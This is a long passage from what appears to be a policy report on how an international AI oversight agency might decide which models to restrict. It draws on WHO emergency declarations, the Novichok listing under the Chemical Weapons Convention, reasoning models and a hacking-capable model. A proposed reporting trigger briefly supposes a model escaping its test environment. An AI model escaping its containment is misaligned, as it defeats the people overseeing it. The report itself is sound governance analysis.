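Experts can all err in the same direction, and averaging their opinions doesn't remove that bias. Staff can correct it if they write down their predictions and check them later, but the correction has to be specific to the kind of task. Biology experts underestimated AI on the virology test and overestimated it in the laboratory, so telling them to be more worried, or less, would have improved one forecast and made the other worse.

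Experts also disagree. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. If an agency gave each model to a single expert, the outcome could depend mostly on which expert was available. This kind of error is easier to reduce. The agency can collect independent estimates and take the median, then let the experts see the evidence and one another's answers. The forecasters' range narrowed considerably after they learned the trial's results and saw the others' answers.

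Pressure from an employer or a government is harder to deal with, because it depends on whose model is under review. A company's testers know when their employer hopes to launch a product. An agency official may hope for a job with that company, or come from a country whose government wants its leading developer to succeed. A larger panel helps only if its members do not all depend on the same people.

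Hong and colleagues' trial shows one way to limit this. They registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know either. An agency could likewise decide how to analyse the results before they arrive, and have graders mark attack plans without knowing which model had helped. But the officials who make the final finding would have to know which model they were restricting, so the method would do less to protect their decision than the evidence behind it.

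### Where the staff would come from

Many of the people who are best at drawing out frontier models' abilities work for the companies that build those models. If the agency hires them, they will bring friendships with former colleagues, shares in the companies and perhaps hopes of going back. The agency could make them sell the shares and wait a year or two before returning to the industry, but each condition would make recruitment harder. National institutes such as AISI and CAISI could lend staff, whose careers would then depend on a government instead of a company. University researchers are more independent, but few of them have worked with unreleased models.

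The forecasting record suggests hiring people with different skills. Virologists can explain which laboratory steps are difficult, machine-learning researchers follow the models closely, and good forecasters may be better at predicting how a trial will turn out. But the agency should not expect to know in advance whose warnings about catastrophe to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.

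Even an independent scientist needs the companies' cooperation. Hong and colleagues used models without their safety filters, which ordinary customers cannot get. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provided part of the funding and had a representative on the study's advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, and the blinding makes it hard to see how they could have influenced the result. But AI companies would welcome that result, and a government that distrusted them might not accept it from an international agency that had similar arrangements with the companies.

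The agency would therefore need its own budget as well as the right to test models without filters. It would also need access to internal records. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, it thought less of the company's monitoring after seeing examples that were not public.

### When a crude rule beats a skilled judge

A panel can make fewer mistakes than a rule and still do more harm if it misses more dangerous models. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. A new compute rule misses 2 of them and wrongly restricts 30 of the 90 harmless ones. A skilled panel misses only 1 and wrongly restricts 9, but when pressed to approve models, it misses 5 and wrongly restricts 3. If it reviews half of the models under such pressure, it averages 3 misses and 6 false alarms, compared with the rule's 2 and 30.

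The table counts a false alarm as 1 unit of harm and a miss as either 10 or 50. All the figures are invented.

| Design | Misses | False alarms | Harm if a miss counts 10 | Harm if a miss counts 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New compute rule | 2 | 30 | 50 | 130 |
| The same rule, out of date | 5 | 30 | 80 | 280 |
| Panel at its best | 1 | 9 | 19 | 59 |
| Panel that is lenient half the time | 3 | 6 | 36 | 156 |
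| New rule, plus the uneven panel with power only to add restrictions | 0.6 | 34 | 40 | 64 |

The uneven panel makes 9 mistakes and the new rule makes 32, but the rule does less harm if a miss is more than 24 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the panel does less harm than the rule only if it is lenient in less than about 37% of cases. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the panel does less harm even if it is lenient in up to 91% of cases. The out-of-date rule does more harm than the uneven panel at any ratio, because it produces more misses and more false alarms.

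This helps explain why people who agree about how crude compute thresholds are can still disagree about whether to use them. MIRI fears that a single miss could end humanity, so it would find even a slightly lenient panel intolerable. Someone who mainly fears epidemics might start from the biology experts' estimates. An increase in yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. That is a large harm to weigh against a delayed product, but a finite one. Since experts' estimates of the underlying risk differ by a factor of 200, the agency's member states would have to choose the ratio politically.

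If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the combination in the last row does less than half as much harm as either the new rule or the uneven panel alone. Under the combination, staff who wrongly think they have found an exception to the rule can cause only a false alarm, and staff under pressure to approve a model cannot lift a restriction that the rule has imposed. Staff would still have to examine the 62 models that the rule does not restrict. The calculation assumes that the panel's mistakes are unrelated to the rule's. If staff give small models only a quick look, they will tend to miss the same ones as the rule, and the combination will do about as much harm as the rule alone.

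## From disease lists to the Director-General's judgment: the International Health Regulations

The World Health Organization (WHO) has tried both a fixed list and expert judgment. For decades, its members had to report outbreaks only if the disease was on a short list. In 2005 they replaced most of the list with a set of questions for national officials, and gave WHO's Director-General the power to declare an international emergency. Both systems come from the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement with 197 member states by the end of 2025.

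### A list of three diseases

The first version of the Regulations, from 1969, covered six diseases. Amendments in 1973 and 1981 cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a release from WHO's regional office for the Americas. The list was easy to apply, but a health ministry that found an unfamiliar and deadly pneumonia did not have to report it, because the duty to report covered only the listed diseases.

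American doctors described the first cases of AIDS in 1981, the year the list shrank to three diseases. Members never added AIDS to the list, so governments had no duty under the Regulations to report it as it spread around the world. Members could have added it only after scientists had recognised it as a new disease. By then many people on several continents already carried HIV, because the virus usually takes years to cause serious illness.

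SARS, a severe pneumonia that appeared in southern China in November 2002, caused the same problem much faster. The Regulations did not require China to report it, and the government told WHO little until February. Researchers identified the virus that spring, but travellers had already carried it to many other countries. About 8,000 people fell ill and nearly 800 died. Gro Harlem Brundtland, then Director-General, issued global alerts and advised against travel to some affected areas, although the Regulations gave her no clear authority to do so.

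The list did not even work well for the diseases on it. Governments expected that if they reported an outbreak, other countries would block their exports and tourists would stay away, so they had good reason to report late or not at all. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, several countries restricted its food exports. A precise trigger makes it clear what a government must report, but it doesn't reduce the losses in trade and tourism that follow from reporting.

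WHO's members had called for a substantial revision in 1995. They finished it ten years later, after SARS had made the need obvious.

### Four questions in place of a list

The 2005 Regulations cover any event that might spread disease internationally, whatever its cause. Each government appoints a National Focal Point, an office that reports to WHO. These offices use Annex 2, a flowchart with three starting points, to decide what to report (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012, *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*).

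| What officials find | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, or SARS | Notify WHO |
| Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, a viral haemorrhagic fever such as Ebola, or certain diseases of regional concern | Answer four questions |
| Any other event of possible international concern, even if nobody knows the cause | Answer the same four questions |

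The questions are:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, officials must notify WHO within 24 hours, according to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*. The flowchart is a mixed design. The first row of the table is an automatic trigger and the last is a catch-all clause. The number of yes answers needed is fixed, but officials have to use judgment for each answer, since the flowchart doesn't define how many deaths make an outbreak serious.

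### Running an outbreak through the flowchart

In the spring of 2026, four health workers died within four days in Ituri, a province in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to WHO's regional office for Africa. Such a cluster of deaths is both serious and unusual, so officials could have answered yes to the first two questions before they had any laboratory results. They would then have had to notify WHO, even without knowing the virus. Under the old list, they would have had no duty to report the outbreak even after identifying the virus, because Ebola was not on it.

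On 15 May a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the Bundibugyo virus, which causes a rare form of Ebola disease. Over the next day or so, Uganda confirmed two cases in its capital, Kampala, among people who had travelled from Congo, which answered the third question. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 8 confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri as of 16 May. The fourth question was no harder to answer, and within days the United States had barred citizens of Congo, Uganda and Sudan from entering.

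The flowchart gives a clear answer in this case, but the outbreak had gone unnoticed for too long. Anderson (2026), in *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk*, quotes a WHO specialist who thought it had probably started a couple of months earlier. The first symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, and fighting had driven health workers from their homes. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to the only laboratory in the country that could test for the virus. The test local laboratories normally used was designed for the more common Zaire strain and did not detect Bundibugyo.

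An AI agency could make the same mistake if its staff tested a model for the wrong abilities. Even good questions about a dangerous model help only after someone has noticed a reason to ask them.

### Would two officials give the same answer?

Thomas Haustein and colleagues tested the flowchart in *Should This Event Be Notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011). They asked every National Focal Point to judge ten invented events, and about three-quarters replied. An expert panel judged the same events independently. A median of 82% of the national officials agreed with the panel on the five events it would have reported, but only 51% agreed on the five it would not have reported.

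*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* found a similar pattern when it applied the flowchart to a set of emerging disease events. The flowchart flagged 95.6% of the events that were of international concern, but cleared only 38% of the others. As a result, only 35.8% of the flagged events were of international concern.

These percentages imply that about 27 in every 100 events in the sample were serious. The flowchart would flag 26 of those and 45 of the 73 less serious ones. According to the study, this is a reasonable trade-off because missing a serious event does far more harm than sending an unnecessary report. It also says the false alarms could become a problem if countries sent many more reports, and cites evidence that few countries were using the flowchart routinely.

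Both studies probably overstate how well the system catches serious events. The officials in Haustein's study judged invented outbreaks, so deciding that one should be reported could not reduce tourism to their country. In a real outbreak, a minister who wants to avoid a report can press officials to call the event "expected" or the risk of spread "not significant", and the vague wording makes either answer easy to defend.

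### The Director-General decides

An event notified to WHO becomes a public health emergency of international concern only if the Director-General determines that it is one. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines such an emergency as an extraordinary event that threatens the health of people in other states through the international spread of disease and potentially requires a coordinated international response. The definition includes no minimum number of cases, deaths or countries.

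The Director-General first consults the governments of the affected countries. If they agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they do not agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. The affected governments may present their case to the committee but cannot postpone its meeting.

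The Director-General must weigh the committee's advice along with the information from governments, the Annex 2 flowchart, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health, travel and trade. But the final decision is the Director-General's alone. The Director-General also chooses the committee's members from a roster of experts, and should include at least one nominated by an affected state.

The head of an AI agency would have less freedom than this under MIRI's draft treaty, because their urgent changes would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. WHO's members can tolerate the Director-General's freedom because a declaration forces them to do very little. A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice" and which expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

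### What the declarations had in common

Directors-General declared eight emergencies between 2009 and 2024. The table compares three of them with the Ebola declaration of 2026.

| Outbreak | Declared | Emergency Committee | Known extent at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in West Africa | 8 August 2014 | Agreed unanimously | About 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | Divided a week earlier, then agreed | About 7,800 confirmed cases in 19 countries |
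| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | Nine members against, six in favour | More than 16,000 cases in 75 countries, with five deaths |
| Ebola in Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Had not met, but agreed two days later | 10 confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths |

The cases have little in common that could serve as a numerical trigger. A threshold of 500 deaths would have been reached too late for COVID-19 and would have excluded mpox. A threshold of 5,000 cases would have missed Ebola in 2014, when more than half of the known patients had died. The Director-General could treat all four as emergencies because the definition refers to the threat to other countries, which depends on how a disease spreads, whether a vaccine exists and how well local hospitals can cope.

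The same freedom allowed long delays. WHO had known about the West African outbreak since March 2014, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that it was out of control. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, concluded in 2015 that the delay in declaring an emergency had been serious and unjustified. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that WHO officials had worried about angering the affected governments, damaging their economies and disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca. These worries were unrelated to how dangerous the virus was, although the Director-General must consider the risk of disrupting travel.

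With COVID-19 the delay was much shorter. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split roughly evenly, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited another week before declaring an emergency. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of the pandemic, thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. It was more critical of the response that followed. Most governments did little in February, which the panel called a lost month, and an earlier declaration might not have made them act sooner.

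In 2022, nine of the committee's fifteen members opposed declaring mpox an emergency. Tedros overruled them, which no Director-General had done before. In May 2026 he declared the Ebola outbreak in the DRC and Uganda an emergency without waiting for a committee. This was also a first, and he had consulted both countries' health ministers beforehand, according to remarks published by WHO (2026). He told the World Health Assembly, where all WHO members meet, that he "did not do this lightly" (UNOG Newsroom, *WHO Director General update on Ebola in DRC and Uganda*, 2026). The committee later supported the decision.

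An earlier outbreak in the same part of Congo raises doubts about consistency. Ebola broke out there in August 2018, and the committee advised against a declaration three times, the last in June 2019, after the virus had reached Uganda. The acting chair explained that a declaration would bring little benefit and might do a lot of harm. Tedros followed the advice each time and did not declare an emergency until July 2019, when more than 1,600 people had died. In 2026 he acted two days after laboratory confirmation.

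Part of the difference has a good medical explanation, since doctors had an effective vaccine in 2018 but none for the Bundibugyo virus in 2026. But the definition of an emergency was the same in both years, and it does not mention whether declaring one would help. The committee of 2019 seems to have confused whether there was an emergency with what to do about it. Lucia Mullen and colleagues analysed the committees' public statements in 2020 and also concluded that committees had applied the criteria inconsistently.

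The 2009 influenza pandemic brought the opposite complaint, that WHO had exaggerated the danger to help drug companies. Several governments had signed contracts that committed them to buy vaccines once WHO announced that the pandemic had reached its highest phase, and the virus turned out to be milder than many had feared. A review committee found no evidence of commercial influence. But the episode suggests that people will question the experts' motives much more closely when a finding automatically costs someone money.

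### Why a fast declaration did not stop Ebola

The 2026 declaration came as quickly as anyone could reasonably ask, but the epidemic still grew. By 17 November, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). More than 60% of the deaths in the preceding three weeks had happened outside treatment centres. WHO considered worsening insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. The Director-General renewed the emergency on 18 November.

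Uganda did far better. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praised its government for quickly controlling transmission, with no new cases since 16 July. The same declaration applied to both countries, so the difference must come mostly from their circumstances and local responses.

The declaration could not force other countries to follow WHO's advice either. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries, and WHO had already warned that border closures push people towards unmonitored crossings. The United States had an entry ban in place anyway. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, also complained that WHO had been slow to identify the outbreak. Tedros replied that WHO supports countries' own work and does not replace it. The Regulations do leave detection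 to governments, but a system that depends on a government at war will sometimes detect outbreaks late.

### A higher level of alarm

After the West African epidemic, the Stocking panel suggested a level of alert below a full emergency, so that WHO could raise concern earlier. In the negotiations after COVID-19, governments considered and rejected a similar proposal for an "early action alert". The amendments they adopted in June 2024 instead added a level above a full emergency, the "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025.

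A pandemic emergency must first meet the definition of an ordinary international emergency, and a communicable disease must be the cause. It must also meet four further conditions:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds what those states' health systems can handle, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
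- It requires rapid and fair international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The Director-General also decides this, by the same procedure. In an early test in May 2026, Tedros and the committee agreed that the Ebola outbreak did not qualify for the new level. They reached the same conclusion in August, although by then the committee viewed the growth of the epidemic in Congo with "grave concern". The new level depends heavily on how widely a disease has spread, so an epidemic can kill thousands of people in one country without reaching it.

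The conditions are more detailed than the old definition, but they are still standards, because someone has to decide how many states are "several" and how much disruption is "substantial". The members added criteria to guide the Director-General's judgment, but again chose not to set numerical thresholds.

Changes to the Regulations bind each member automatically unless it rejects them within a set period, which for these amendments was ten months for most members. Eleven states rejected them. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines said they needed parliamentary approval and planned to withdraw their rejections once they had it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political objections, mostly about sovereignty. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects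 WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025).

If the Director-General declared a pandemic emergency now, it would be unclear what that meant for a state that never accepted the category. So far this uncertainty has had no practical effect.

An AI agency might want to copy the opt-out rule so that it could revise its thresholds without waiting for dozens of parliaments to ratify each change. This would be a serious advantage because algorithms improve quickly. But a handful of refusals would do more damage to an AI treaty than to the health regulations. WHO can still fight Ebola in Congo if Argentina rejects an amendment, whereas a lower compute threshold would not reach most of the leading developers if the United States rejected it.

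### An Annex 2 for AI models

The flowchart could be adapted fairly easily. A treaty might require a government to notify the agency whenever someone steals the parameters of a leading model, a model escapes from its test environment, or a training run exceeds a compute threshold. For any other model that causes concern, national officials would answer four questions:

1. Could the model cause serious harm?
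2. Is it unusually capable for its size or cost?
3. Could it spread beyond its developer's control, for example through theft or public release?
4. Are other states likely to respond with restrictions or a rival project?

The hacking model in the earlier example was trained with half as much computation as the treaty's threshold. Under the flowchart, officials would answer yes to the first question because the model can break into an electricity company's network, and yes to the second because nobody expected such a small model to be able to. They would have to report the model without waiting for the agency to lower the threshold or add hacking models to a list. Chemical weapons inspectors also use both lists and a general criterion, for much the same reason.

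The reliability studies give a rough idea of the workload. Suppose 165 models exist, 10 of them are dangerous, and the AI questions work as well as the disease questions did in the validity study. Officials would flag 9 or 10 of the dangerous models and about 96 of the harmless ones. That would be acceptable if agency staff examined the roughly 106 flagged models, but not if two yes answers led directly to a ban. Even this estimate may be too optimistic, since doctors have centuries of experience with epidemics and know far better what a serious one looks like than anyone knows what a dangerous AI model looks like.

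The agency would also need a way to learn about models that governments do not report. WHO may use information from sources other than the government concerned, such as doctors, journalists or neighbouring countries, and ask that government to verify it. The government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. If it refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO can share what it knows with other states. SARS showed how useful outside sources could be, because news of the outbreak reached the outside world before China had given WHO a full account.

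This works because outbreaks are hard to keep inside a country. Patients travel, relatives talk, and a foreign hospital can identify the virus without permission from the government where the outbreak began, as happened in Uganda in May 2026. A secret training run leaves far fewer traces. If the developer used the model only in-house, outsiders might first learn of it from a cyberattack. An AI agency would therefore need inspectors, access to company records and protection for whistleblowers to get the kind of information that WHO often gets from a doctor's phone call.

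WHO's approach is even harder to apply to AI because its declarations are weak. Governments let one official declare an emergency alone because they can ignore the advice that follows. Even so, a finding that triggered vaccine contracts in 2009 led to accusations of corruption, and in 2014 WHO officials hesitated to declare an emergency for fear of offending governments. The pressure would be much greater if a declaration could shut down a company's best model, and governments might refuse to give one person that power.

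The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO members adopted in 2025, will give the Director-General's declarations automatic legal effects for the states that join. Most of the obligations concern preparation, cooperation and access to medicines, and none lets WHO close a border or a factory.

An AI agency could start with similarly modest consequences. Its Director-General might be able to declare a model dangerous without a council vote. The developer's government might then have to share test results within a few days and attend an emergency meeting. A ban would still require a vote or an automatic trigger that states had accepted in advance. The Director-General could raise the alarm early, because a mistake would do little harm. But if a company were about to release a dangerous model for anyone to download, a meeting a few days later could be too late.

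## Risks that no list or number foresaw

Under the health regulations, officials can report a disease that nobody has named. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans even weapons that nobody has invented yet. It also lists particular chemicals, but the lists do not define what is banned.

### A general ban, with lists for inspectors

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, applies whether or not the chemical is on a list, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a guide from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the convention. A waterworks may store chlorine to purify drinking water, but the same chlorine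 becomes a chemical weapon if an army intends to release it over a town.

Inspectors use the lists, called schedules, to know where to look. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, and Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that also have peaceful uses. States must declare facilities that work with Schedule 1 chemicals and let inspectors in, although laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt (Costanzi and Koblentz, *Updating the CWC*, 2020).

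Inspectors cannot visit every factory that handles poisonous chemicals, so they need a list. Lists are also easier to apply. Kelle (2022) points out in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that even checking whether a molecule belongs to a listed family, though simple for a chemist, is impractical for many of the officials who have to do it.

### Novichok: banned in 2018, listed in 2020

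On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. In June, in a nearby town, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same agent, and she later died.

Novichoks were not on any schedule, although Western governments had known about them by the 1990s. Costanzi and Koblentz explain that these governments kept Novichoks out of the treaty negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and to avoid advertising a new class of weapon. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 and found nothing they could verify. An AI agency could have the same difficulty listing dangerous training methods, because a public list would tell people what to try.

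Members took more than two years to change the list:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 April 2018 | The OPCW reports that independent laboratories have confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical |
| October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose listing two families of Novichoks |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia proposes five groups of chemicals |
| 14 January 2019 | The OPCW's Executive Council recommends the joint proposal |
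| 25 February 2019 | The council rejects Russia's package, mainly because one group does not meet the criteria |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first decision and Burundi to the second |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference of all members adopts both proposals, without the disputed group |
| 7 June 2020 | The new entries take effect |

Under *Article XV* of the convention, a change that the council recommends is approved if no member objects within 90 days, and it normally takes effect 180 days after members are notified. Without Russia's objection, the joint proposal could have taken effect around October 2019. The objection delayed it by about eight months, but a single state could not block the change, because an objection sent the decision to the conference.

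The attack was illegal regardless of the delay, because the general purpose criterion already banned any use of a Novichok as a weapon. Britain could therefore accuse Russia of a breach within days, and Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats. Russia denied any involvement.

The delay did affect inspections. Until June 2020, no state had to declare a laboratory just because it worked with Novichoks, and a state that had dismantled its laboratory by then never had to. A month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say Novichoks originated. Nobody can say whether earlier listing would have prevented the attack, but it would have given inspectors a reason to ask about Shikhany.

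The new entries were very broad. Kelle estimates that the joint proposal's two families contain about 300 billion possible molecules, and critics complained that some might not be very toxic. Yet in August 2020, little more than two months after the change, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a Novichok that combined features of two of the new entries but was still not on the list.

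Alexei Navalny died in prison in 2024. In February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that laboratories had found epibatidine, a frog toxin, in samples from his body, and they reported Russia to the OPCW (Government of Sweden, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands*, 2026). Russia replied that epibatidine falls outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. This argument is weak because the convention's definition covers any toxic chemical, whatever its origin (Lieber Institute, *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny*, 2026). But a state accused under a general clause can always dispute what the clause covers, which is harder when the chemical is listed by name.

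### Reasoning models

AI also had a surprise in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much pretraining to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science. OpenAI probably made this gain with less than 20% more training computation. The ninefold figure is very uncertain, but it equals two years of algorithmic progress at a rate of threefold a year.

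A compute threshold would hardly have registered the change. o1 used at most 20% more computation than GPT-4o, so a threshold could have separated the two only if GPT-4o had already reached at least 83% of it. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that DeepSeek-R1, which scored similarly to o1, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and 6 × 10²³ for reasoning training. The total is little more than a third of the EU's threshold. A limit on pretraining loss would have missed the gain completely.

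MIRI's draft does better here, because it allows at most 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model. DeepSeek's reasoning stage used six times that much. But Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which learned partly from examples written by another reasoning model, needed only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of reinforcement learning, or roughly 11 hours on a single H100 at full speed. The limit might therefore have stopped developers from working out the method, but not from copying it.

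A trigger based on test scores would have worked only if the treaty had named the right tests. The improvement was clearest on science questions and school mathematics competitions, and diplomats worried about weapons would have had little reason to include those.

Staff with access to OpenAI's research could have seen reasoning models coming, because the company had reportedly worked on them since 2023. They would have noticed that a small amount of extra training produced a large gain, and that the company could easily afford much more of it. About three months after o1, OpenAI announced o3, which had ten times as much reasoning training. However, better performance in mathematics is not dangerous in itself, so staff would have had good reason to demand more information but little reason to stop anything.

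On paper, the EU already had a catch-all clause, because the Commission can designate models below its threshold. Caputo expected the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, since officials would use it to decide which models to examine. Inspectors use the chemical schedules in the same way. Caputo also noted that the law covers "models", while new risks may come from systems and agents built around them, so even a catch-all clause can be too narrow if its drafters choose the wrong term.

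### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had similar tools. AI-enabled hacking was already a familiar danger. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had brought a marked jump in hacking ability in February, and that the UK government thought AI's hacking abilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. Anyone planning for the older rate would have expected 2.8-fold growth in a year instead of eightfold.

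Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measured the jump by combining about fifteen tests, most of which measure whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were searching much harder. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. One researcher with early access said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that AI had already been finding more bugs than people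 could handle "for months if not years".

Anthropic has not published how much computation it used to train Mythos. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably have covered the model, possibly before training ended, but it would also have covered many models that were much worse at hacking. A score on an established test would not have helped much either, because several of the tests that people first used to compare Mythos with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, and the difference became clear only on newer ones.

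States could instead have restricted any model more than six months ahead of the trend. Mythos would have exceeded that threshold on the central estimate, but the interval extends well below it. Epoch AI also did not publish its analysis until 11 June, nine weeks after the announcement.

Anthropic's staff acted much sooner because they had the model. Agency staff could have done the same if they had had access during training and kept testing. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, so inspectors who had tested only that version could reasonably have concluded that nothing unusual was happening.

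Western intelligence services knew about Novichoks, OpenAI knew about reasoning models and Anthropic knew about Mythos before any outside body could act on them. A general clause is therefore of limited use unless people with inside knowledge have to share it. After Salisbury, the OPCW asked its members for information on new nerve agents. Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying, and it sent papers and patents that were already public.

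### Powers for dangers outside the rules

An agency could have a catch-all clause, an emergency power that expires, or a default that forbids unfamiliar methods until staff approve them. The table shows what each might have done if it had been in force at the time.

| Power | Reasoning models | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all clause that staff apply | Little ground for a restriction | Staff could forbid public release but allow defensive use |
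| Emergency power lasting 30 days | Staff could tighten the limit on further training | Staff could delay release until 7 May |
| Ban on unfamiliar methods without approval | OpenAI would need approval before its first large run | No effect if Anthropic used familiar methods |

A catch-all clause for AI could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's test of purpose and quantity. Under that test, a security company might be allowed to offer a powerful hacking model to a few hundred vetted customers, but not to everyone. Anthropic's restricted release followed much the same logic.

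The clause would still be harder to apply than the chemical one. AI developers usually do not intend to harm people, unlike someone who stores a nerve agent for an attack, so the AI clause would have to depend mainly on what a model can do and would cover many innocent companies. Competent testers can also disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas independent laboratories can agree on what a molecule is.

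An emergency power lets staff act before they have finished gathering evidence, so it has to last long enough for them to finish. The 30 days in MIRI's draft may be too short. Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, publicly accused Russia on 12 March 2018. A 30-day measure that began that day would have expired on 11 April, one day before the OPCW reported its laboratory results. For Mythos, the council would have had early test results from AISI by day 30, but not Epoch AI's comparison, which came on day 65. A limit of 90 days looks more realistic for a disputed case, although it gives the staff more power.

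A ban on unfamiliar methods is the only one of these powers that works before anyone has seen evidence of danger. Medicines regulators treat new drugs similarly. But most new training methods are harmless, and companies try many of them. Staff would also have to decide what counts as new. Epoch AI found it hard to say where "reasoning training" begins, because developers also teach models to reason with written examples, an older technique. The ban makes most sense for large training runs, where a review costs little compared with the run and inspectors have some chance of noticing a violation.

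### An open grant of power

Critics of catch-all clauses say that states cannot know what they are agreeing to. Almost any leading model "could cause serious harm" in the wrong hands, so staff with that phrase in their mandate could restrict whichever company they or their governments disliked. Companies could not plan for such restrictions, and every finding would look political to the country concerned. When 45 states used the chemical convention to question Russia about Navalny in 2021, Russia accused several of them of misusing the treaty for political ends.

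States can answer part of this objection by limiting the staff's powers. The clause might let staff delay a release, demand access for testers and require better protection against theft, but not order a company to delete a model. A two-month delay would have done little harm to Anthropic, which was already withholding Mythos from the public. It would do much more harm to a company that had planned an immediate release.

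A time limit prevents a mistaken finding from becoming permanent, as long as staff cannot simply reissue it. The treaty could require new evidence for any renewal. This would constrain staff who had merely guessed wrong, but it would do little to stop staff who were determined to find something, because testers can nearly always produce another result.

The rules could also require the council to confirm the measure. If the measure lapses when members cannot agree, as in MIRI's draft, a developer's government can end it by delaying agreement until the deadline. Under the chemical convention, a change to the lists is approved unless a member objects, in which case the full membership decides. An AI agency could use that rule for emergency measures, so that one government could force a vote but could not end the restriction alone. The full membership would have to meet within weeks, however.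 When Russia objected under the convention in April 2019, the members did not resolve the objection until November.

States could also require the agency to replace each use of the catch-all clause with a specific rule within, say, a year. If staff restricted a model because of a new training method, they would have to propose a definition of that method, and the restriction would end if the members rejected the definition. Companies would then have a rule they could plan around. The Navalny case suggests that someone would soon find a variant the definition did not cover, so the catch-all clause would have to stay in force.

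## Who gains power under each design: councils, staff and powerful states

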